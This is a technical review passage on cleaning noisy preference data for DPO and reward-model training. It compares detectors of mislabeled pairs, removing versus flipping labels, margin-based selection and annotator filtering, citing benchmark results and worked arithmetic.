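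Because $z$ compares each margin with the average, a label can look suspicious even when the model agrees with it. PLC-DPO detected random flips fairly well. With 20% of labels flipped, the flip weight averaged 0.47 on the flipped labels and 0.20 on the rest. It did much worse when Cho and colleagues flipped hard pairs. With 5% of labels flipped this way, the flip weight averaged only 0.07 on the flipped labels and 0.28 on the rest, and flip was the leading case for 26% of all pairs.

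Like meta-reweighted DPO, PLC-DPO relies on the judgement of the model being trained, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when that model has systematic errors. A model that has learned from its labels to prefer long answers would have a low margin on a label that correctly favours a short one, so PLC-DPO might reverse that label and strengthen the bias. Neither study measured this risk, because neither added errors tied to length or any other feature of the responses.

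## Removing, correcting and selecting preference data

Noise-tolerant losses keep every pair and change how much each one counts. Developers can also clean the dataset before training by finding pairs whose labels look wrong and removing them or swapping the labels. Cleaned data work with any training method, and developers can inspect the pairs they removed. But a filter can reject correct labels because they depart from the standard it applies.

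### How developers find suspect pairs

The simplest detector is an AI judge. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tests a version in which GPT-4o reads both responses in random order and scores each from 1 to 10. If the rejected response gets the higher score, the label counts as wrong. Checking the roughly 160,000 pairs in Anthropic's HH dataset this way costs about $350.

The reward-gap method needs no outside judge. Yeh and Li credit it to a 2024 paper by Wang and co-authors, a different team from the one behind HelpSteer2-Preference. It has three steps:

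1. Train eight reward models on the dataset itself, each with a different random seed.
2. For each pair, subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, and average this gap over the eight models.
3. Treat the pairs with the smallest gaps, such as the bottom 20%, as wrong.

This can work because a reward model learns general patterns from all the pairs. If annotators usually chose accurate answers but one pair has the inaccurate answer labelled as better, the model will tend to score the accurate answer higher, unless it has memorised the label. For the same reason, the method can't find errors that are common to most of the dataset, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer. The cut-off is also arbitrary, because the bottom 20% may include pairs for which the models' scores match the label.

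A committee of outside reward models doesn't learn the dataset's biases. Yeh and Li used six public models with high scores on RewardBench. A model votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher. One version of the method flags a pair only if all six models vote against its label, and another requires a majority of at least four. Suppose each model orders 80% of pairs correctly and their errors are independent. The majority rule would then catch 90% of the wrong labels and flag under 2% of the correct ones. The unanimous rule would catch only 26% of the wrong labels but flag almost no correct ones.

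Real committees are less independent than this. Three of the six models are versions of Gemma-2-27B. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench share a base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data.

The remaining methods look for poor prompts or responses. Two of them use a model to tag each prompt by what it asks for. They keep 6,000 prompts, either those with the most tags or a set with varied tags. Others use the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score, which compares how surprising a response is to a language model with and without the prompt:

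$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{\text{ppl}(y \mid x)}{\text{ppl}(y)}$$

Here ppl is perplexity, which is higher for more surprising text. A score above 1 means the prompt makes the response harder to predict, so the response may not answer the prompt. Developers can filter on the chosen response's score or on the difference between the two responses' scores.

### Removing a pair or swapping its label

Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 pairs have wrong labels, and a detector flags 2,500 pairs, of which 1,500 are mislabeled. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 7,500 pairs with 1,000 errors, or 13.3%. Flipping their labels instead corrects 1,500 errors but introduces 1,000 new ones. With the 1,000 errors that the detector missed, that makes 2,000 errors in 10,000 pairs, or 20%.

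The result depends on how many of the flagged labels are truly wrong:

| Truly wrong among the 2,500 flagged | Errors after removal | Errors after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (40%) | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| 1,500 (60%) | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| 2,250 (90%) | 3.3% | 5.0% |

Removing the flagged pairs lowers the dataset's error rate if more than 25% of them are mislabeled, because 25% is the error rate of the whole dataset here. Flipping their labels lowers it only if more than half are wrong.

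Flipping keeps more data than removal. Chowdhury and colleagues' work on robust DPO implies that $n$ pairs with a random error rate $e$ are equivalent to roughly $n(1-2e)^2$ clean ones. If 60% of the flagged labels are wrong, removal leaves the equivalent of about 4,000 clean pairs and flipping leaves 3,600. If 90% are wrong, removal leaves 6,500 and flipping leaves 8,100. The two are equal when about 68% of the flagged labels are wrong.

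This arithmetic assumes that one response in each pair is better. If both are bad, as with the two burglary plans in HH, flipping the label replaces one arbitrary label with another, while removing the pair loses nothing of value.

### Thirteen methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li's benchmark, PrefCleanBench, compares 13 combinations of detector and treatment. They cleaned HH, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers to deliberately harmful prompts. For each cleaned version and each original, they trained Llama3-8B first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO on the pairs.

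A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained models' answers. GPT-4o also compared answers to 200 test prompts from the model trained on cleaned data with those from the model trained on the original data, judging each pair in both orders. The table shows the average reward and then the share of prompts on which the model trained on cleaned data won or tied.

| Method | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
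|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| AI judge, remove | 6.11 (49.0%) | 4.19 (67.5%) | 6.93 (73.0%) | 5.66 (47.0%) |
| AI judge, flip | 5.77 (57.0%) | 3.99 (58.5%) | 5.75 (62.5%) | 5.30 (51.5%) |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 (68.0%) | 3.89 (68.0%) | 6.48 (66.5%) | 6.53 (63.5%) |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 (52.0%) | 4.11 (69.0%) | 6.13 (64.5%) | 5.21 (46.5%) |
| All six models, remove | 6.28 (61.5%) | 4.05 (63.0%) | 3.27 (52.5%) | 5.21 (52.0%) |
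| All six models, flip | 6.84 (62.5%) | 4.02 (63.0%) | 3.20 (55.5%) | 5.37 (42.0%) |
| Majority of six, remove | 7.29 (70.5%) | 4.25 (65.0%) | 8.48 (77.0%) | 6.83 (75.0%) |
| Majority of six, flip | 7.01 (69.5%) | 4.03 (63.5%) | 3.18 (55.0%) | 5.46 (49.5%) |
| Keep prompts with most tags | 6.72 (76.0%) | 4.00 (63.5%) | 7.03 (78.0%) | 6.52 (55.0%) |
| Keep prompts with varied tags | 6.77 (69.5%) | 3.91 (63.5%) | 7.17 (71.0%) | 6.68 (62.5%) |
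| IFD of chosen response, remove | 3.97 (38.5%) | 3.84 (58.0%) | 6.24 (67.5%) | 5.83 (53.0%) |
| IFD difference, remove | 5.82 (73.0%) | 3.99 (69.0%) | 7.11 (77.0%) | 6.75 (65.0%) |
| IFD difference, flip | 5.33 (56.5%) | 4.07 (65.0%) | 5.23 (66.0%) | 5.50 (47.5%) |

Only removing the pairs that a majority of the committee voted against raised the average reward on all four datasets. Flipping the same pairs raised it on HH and lowered it on the other three. Across the five detectors that Yeh and Li tried with both treatments, removal gave the higher reward in 16 of 20 comparisons. The exception is the unanimous committee, where each treatment did better on two datasets. That fits the arithmetic above, since labels that all six models vote against are the most likely to be wrong.

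To find out why flipping did badly, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority rule had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The responses were often generic or invented, so the model would learn little from the pair in either order. Some flagged pairs also had correct labels. The training recipe may have made the results worse, because the model learns to imitate the chosen responses before DPO starts, and flipping a pair makes its rejected response the chosen one.

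The committee may have beaten the single AI judge simply because six strong reward models make fewer mistakes together than GPT-4o does alone. Yeh and Li's explanation is less convincing. They observe that when both responses are harmful, a judge that must pick one will keep the pair about half the time, and they argue that the committee would be more likely to remove the pair because its votes would be mixed. But a three-to-three split keeps the pair. If each of the six models voted at random, at least four would vote against the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the judge.

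### How far to trust the benchmark

None of the four datasets has verified labels, so the benchmark can't show how many of the removed pairs were mislabeled. Yeh and Li acknowledge this and propose that future benchmarks include a partly verified set.

The two measures also often conflict. The win-or-tie rate is above 50% in 45 of the table's 52 results, but the average reward rose in only 22. This may be partly because a tie counts as a full win, so two equally good models would both score above 50%. With 200 prompts, each rate also has a margin of error of up to 7 points.

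Label quality does not easily explain one result on PKU-SafeRLHF. Removing the pairs that all six models voted against cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, but also removing pairs with four or five votes against them raised it to 8.48. Training may have led the model to adopt one of two styles, such as refusing or complying, for reasons unrelated to the errors removed. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how often that happens.

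Yeh and Li use models both to choose which pairs to remove and to evaluate the results. This overlap did not obviously favour the AI judge, which cleaned HelpSteer2 badly even according to GPT-4o's evaluation. It could still favour the committee, because the reward model that scores the answers may favour the same kinds of answers as the committee. When Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models, removal by majority beat no cleaning in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, one of the reward models gave its highest UltraFeedback score to the model trained on uncleaned data. These results support the committee's ranking among methods, but the scores still all come from reward models. Human judgements did agree well with GPT-4o's on a sample of 50 prompts from HH.

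For the reward-gap and IFD methods, Yeh and Li tried removing different shares of the data and reported the best result, which flatters these methods. A developer would have to choose the share before seeing any test results. Average rewards for removal by reward gap were:

| Share removed | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
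| 10% | 6.14 | 3.99 | 6.00 | 5.66 |
| 20% | 5.93 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| 30% | 6.33 | 3.84 | 5.88 | 6.40 |
| 40% | 6.06 | 3.73 | 5.87 | 6.54 |

Yeh and Li conclude that the best share of data to clean is between 20% and 30%. When measured by average reward, however, the best share is different for each dataset, and on UltraFeedback every share they tested did worse than no cleaning. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so they may contain few of the careless errors that this method finds.

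With Llama3-8B and seven other training algorithms, removal by majority vote raised the average reward in 26 of 28 cases. One exception was a large fall on HelpSteer2, from 6.92 to 4.31, although that model still had a win-or-tie rate of 70.5% with GPT-4o as the judge. With DPO and five base models, the reward rose in all ten cases on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF but in only five of ten on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The method seems useful on some datasets and close to neutral on others.

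### Curation at the scale of millions

Public preference datasets now contain more pairs than any team could check by hand. The developers of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a series of reward models, collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained on 26 million of them. They worked in two stages. The first covered about a million pairs over eight rounds:

1. A language model describes each pair, including the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and what a good answer needs.
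2. People check some of the pairs and correct the descriptions. They may use search engines, AI assistants and tools that run code, but the final judgement must be their own. Their verdicts are called gold labels.
3. Language models label other pairs, producing silver labels. The developers train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
4. For each gold pair, the system fetches similar unchecked pairs, more of them where the reward model did badly. Language models label these after seeing similar gold examples.

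The system fetches eight pairs when the reward model gives the human choice a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less. When $p$ is higher, it fetches $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, which is four pairs when $p$ is 0.6 and one when $p$ is 0.9.

The second stage is fully automated. A pair keeps its label if the best reward model from the first stage scores the chosen response higher, even narrowly. Language models judge the remaining pairs. A pair passes a further filter only if its original label agrees with a reward model trained solely on gold labels and with either the language models or the first-stage reward model.

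In tests on an early version with 16 million pairs, adding curated pairs kept improving the reward model, while adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not lift it above the one trained on the small starting set. After training on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of that version, a model with 8 billion parameters had a higher average on six benchmarks than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Those two models differ in more than their data, so the comparison of curated and uncurated pairs is better evidence that curation helps.

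People made the largest difference, but mainly when they had help. In the first round, filtering by language models alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and human filtering improved it by 2.3. A separate test compared ways of working, each on a different set of pairs:

| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new data (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
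| The same, plus the descriptions | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, including search and other tools | 74.2 |

Before any curation, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators could be due to the pairs they happened to get.

Flipping labels worked for Skywork, unlike in PrefCleanBench. Its developers swapped labels in the discarded pool and found gains at every stage. Adding such pairs to the final training data raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Skywork's checks may have been more precise, so that well over 68% of the flipped labels had been wrong. The tests also differ, since Skywork's benchmarks measure whether a reward model orders responses correctly, while PrefCleanBench measures the answers of a model that has also learned to imitate the chosen responses.

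### Which pairs people should check

Skywork's first stage divides the labeling between people and models. People label a small set of pairs, the reward model is tested on that set, and cheaper language models then label more pairs like the ones it got wrong. The more common proposal is to have people label the pairs on which models are uncertain or disagree, as Nakamura and colleagues suggested for political texts.

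Results from PersEvalBench show how much that could reduce errors. Its judge models picked the same response in both orders on 90.5% of pairs, and were wrong both times on about 6% of all pairs. If people labeled the other 9.5% and were right 90% of the time, the total error rate would fall from 11% to about 7%. About six of every seven remaining errors would be on pairs that no person saw, so people should also check a random sample of those pairs.

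Developers can also check a random sample of the pairs that a detector flags to estimate how many of the flagged labels are wrong. A sample of 200 would give that share to within about 7 percentage points, which is often precise enough to choose between removing the flagged pairs and flipping their labels.

### Are close pairs noise or information?

Developers can select pairs by margin (how much better the chosen response appears to be) instead of looking for wrong labels. Researchers disagree about whether to keep the pairs with large margins or those with small ones.

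Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue for training on pairs whose two responses are close in reward. They take a model already trained with DPO, calculate the rewards that its probabilities imply, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap $\Delta$ between chosen and rejected. DPO multiplies the training step for each pair by $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. This factor is 0.5 when the gap is zero and 0.12 when $\beta\Delta$ is 2, so training on a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin changes the model little. Qi and colleagues report that training on this 10% worked better than training on data chosen by five other selection methods, and better than training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases.

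The argument leaves out a second factor in the full formula for the size of the training step. This factor measures how strongly the gap responds to changes in the model. It is small for two nearly identical responses, so the model also learns little from a close pair of that kind. The argument also takes the gap from the selecting model, whereas the model in training starts with a gap of zero on every pair, so $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is the same for all pairs at first.

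More seriously, Qi and colleagues rank pairs by signed gap, with the most negative first, even though their theory treats negative gaps as undesirable because they suggest a reversed label. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) finds that in 20–30% of pairs in popular datasets, a reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one. If implied rewards behave similarly, the selected 10% could consist entirely of pairs that PrefCleanBench's detectors would flag.

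Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, argue for wide margins. Wrong labels shrink the differences that a model learns, and selecting pairs with large margins pushes the other way. These pairs are also less likely to have reversed labels. The method, called BeeS, combines the margin from an outside reward model with the margin implied by a small model trained with DPO. It converts each margin into a probability $p_i$ that the label is right, and combines them:

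$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

Two sources with $p_i$ of 0.9 give a combined probability of 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.79. If either source has a $p_i$ of zero, the combined probability is zero unless the other is certain, so one low margin is usually enough to exclude a pair. Deng and colleagues report that training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback scores 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than training on all of it. They also warn that wide margins can inflate the learned differences too much, so training needs early stopping or a similar restraint.

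Both groups may be right about their own experiments, because they measure closeness differently. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between implied and outside margins. Some pairs with a large implied margin had a strongly negative margin under the outside reward model, and vice versa. A pair that Qi and colleagues would call difficult could therefore be easy for an outside reward model. Part of both gains may also come from training on less data, since Deng and colleagues note that too much data can degrade a model.

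Other work mostly favours pairs with clear margins, though not always the widest. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generated 200 responses per prompt and scored them with a reward model. Pairs with small margins did poorly. The best pairs usually combined a response scoring two standard deviations above the mean with one scoring two below. They beat pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, possibly because extreme scores more often reflect the reward model's mistakes. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best pairs gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points above the conventional method. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to prefer wide margins. It shows that training converges faster on pairs where the reward and the model's own probabilities both clearly favour the same response, although faster convergence doesn't guarantee a better final model.

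The exact threshold may matter little. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) varied the minimum margin from one to five points on a scoring rubric. The number of selected pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. The study had no run without a filter, so it can't show whether filtering helped. However, *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) found that a threshold suited to one dataset can work badly on another. Its loss reduces the weight of pairs whose gap exceeds a chosen percentile of the gaps in the dataset. The percentile that suited a dataset with large gaps made a model trained on one with small gaps perform much worse and begin to repeat itself.

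Much of the dispute over close pairs comes from treating them all the same. A gap can be small because the responses are nearly identical, because the prompt was too poor for either to be good, or because one response is more accurate and the other friendlier. *When Data is the Algorithm* finds that prompt quality and margins are strongly correlated, so filtering by margin also partly filters by prompt quality. That may be why keeping 6,000 prompts with many tags did so well on HH, where it discarded more than 95% of the data. Little is lost by removing near-identical responses or poor prompts. Pairs that require a trade-off are more useful because they show how much people value accuracy against tone. A single label is least reliable on these pairs, so collecting several labels from different annotators would help more than filtering them out.

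### Removing whole annotators

Developers who know which annotator gave each label can remove all the labels from unreliable annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes the Community Alignment dataset, from which the team removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several checks. The published dataset has labels from 3,603 people.

Every annotator first completed ten training tasks, and 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests. In one test, the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, and only one response was such an essay. The others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Anyone who failed two tests had to leave. Ten tasks contain only about one test on average, so this rule probably caught few careless people by itself. The team also screened annotators in groups of 500, and a group could start the main task only after it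 had passed 85% of its tests.

The other check was a written reason for each choice. Auditors rated the reasons as high, medium or low quality, and each group needed at least 85% rated medium or better. In the main phase, annotators gave reasons for 28% of their choices. The team removed people who repeatedly wrote poor reasons, pasted the same text or appeared to use AI to write their reasons.

Neither check measures agreement with other annotators. A person with unusual religious or political views can pass both, whereas a filter for agreement would probably exclude them. The checks also have an advantage over the within-theme measure of inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues used, which may wrongly classify permissive people as unreliable.

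The written check can still exclude people for reasons unrelated to their preferences. Annotators in all five countries, including those who judged responses in Hindi or Portuguese, had to write their reasons in English so that the auditors could read them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* warns that the data may not represent people who speak no English, and suggests that the requirement made less educated people harder to recruit. Annotators over 55 often struggled with the software and needed help by video call, which left some of their work late or incomplete. Comparing the age, education and language of the removed annotators with those of the rest would show whether quality control narrowed the sample.

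### What consensus filters remove

Many teams keep only pairs on which annotators agree. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students in computer science label every item in a benchmark of reward models that covers text, images, video and audio. They discarded 23% because the stated criterion was invalid, and then 15% because the labels conflicted. Discarding items with conflicting labels makes sense for a test that needs one right answer per item, but it also removes the cases that reward models may find hardest.

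Filtering training data for annotator agreement can reduce the share of labels that reflect a minority preference much more than majority voting would. Suppose 30% of people prefer brief answers and 70% prefer detailed ones. Without a filter, 30% of labels favour brief answers. If three annotators judge each pair and the majority decides the label, 22% do. If developers keep only unanimous pairs, the share falls to 7%.

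Reward-gap filtering can remove a minority preference altogether. A reward model trained on the original labels learns to score detailed answers higher if they usually win, so every label favouring a brief answer has a negative gap. If the cut-off is high enough to catch these pairs, removing or flipping them turns a 70–30 split into unanimity. A benchmark that scores the result with another reward model may then count this as an improvement. Yeh and Li acknowledge that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, but their measures can't detect this.

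Removing labels that models disagree with can also discard correct expert labels. Suppose a pharmacist labels 1,000 pairs about medication and gets 95% right, while a committee of models gets only 60% right, with independent errors. The committee will flag 410 of the pharmacist's labels, of which only 30 are wrong. Removing all 410 lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.4%, but it discards 380 correct labels, including all those that could have corrected the models' misconceptions. Flipping the flagged labels instead would raise the error rate to 40%.

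The descriptions in Skywork's first stage record how objective and how controversial each choice is, which suggests a partial remedy. Developers could apply consensus filters only to questions with a right answer that most annotators can recognise. They could have another expert review the flagged labels on specialist questions, and keep the disagreement on contested questions as data.
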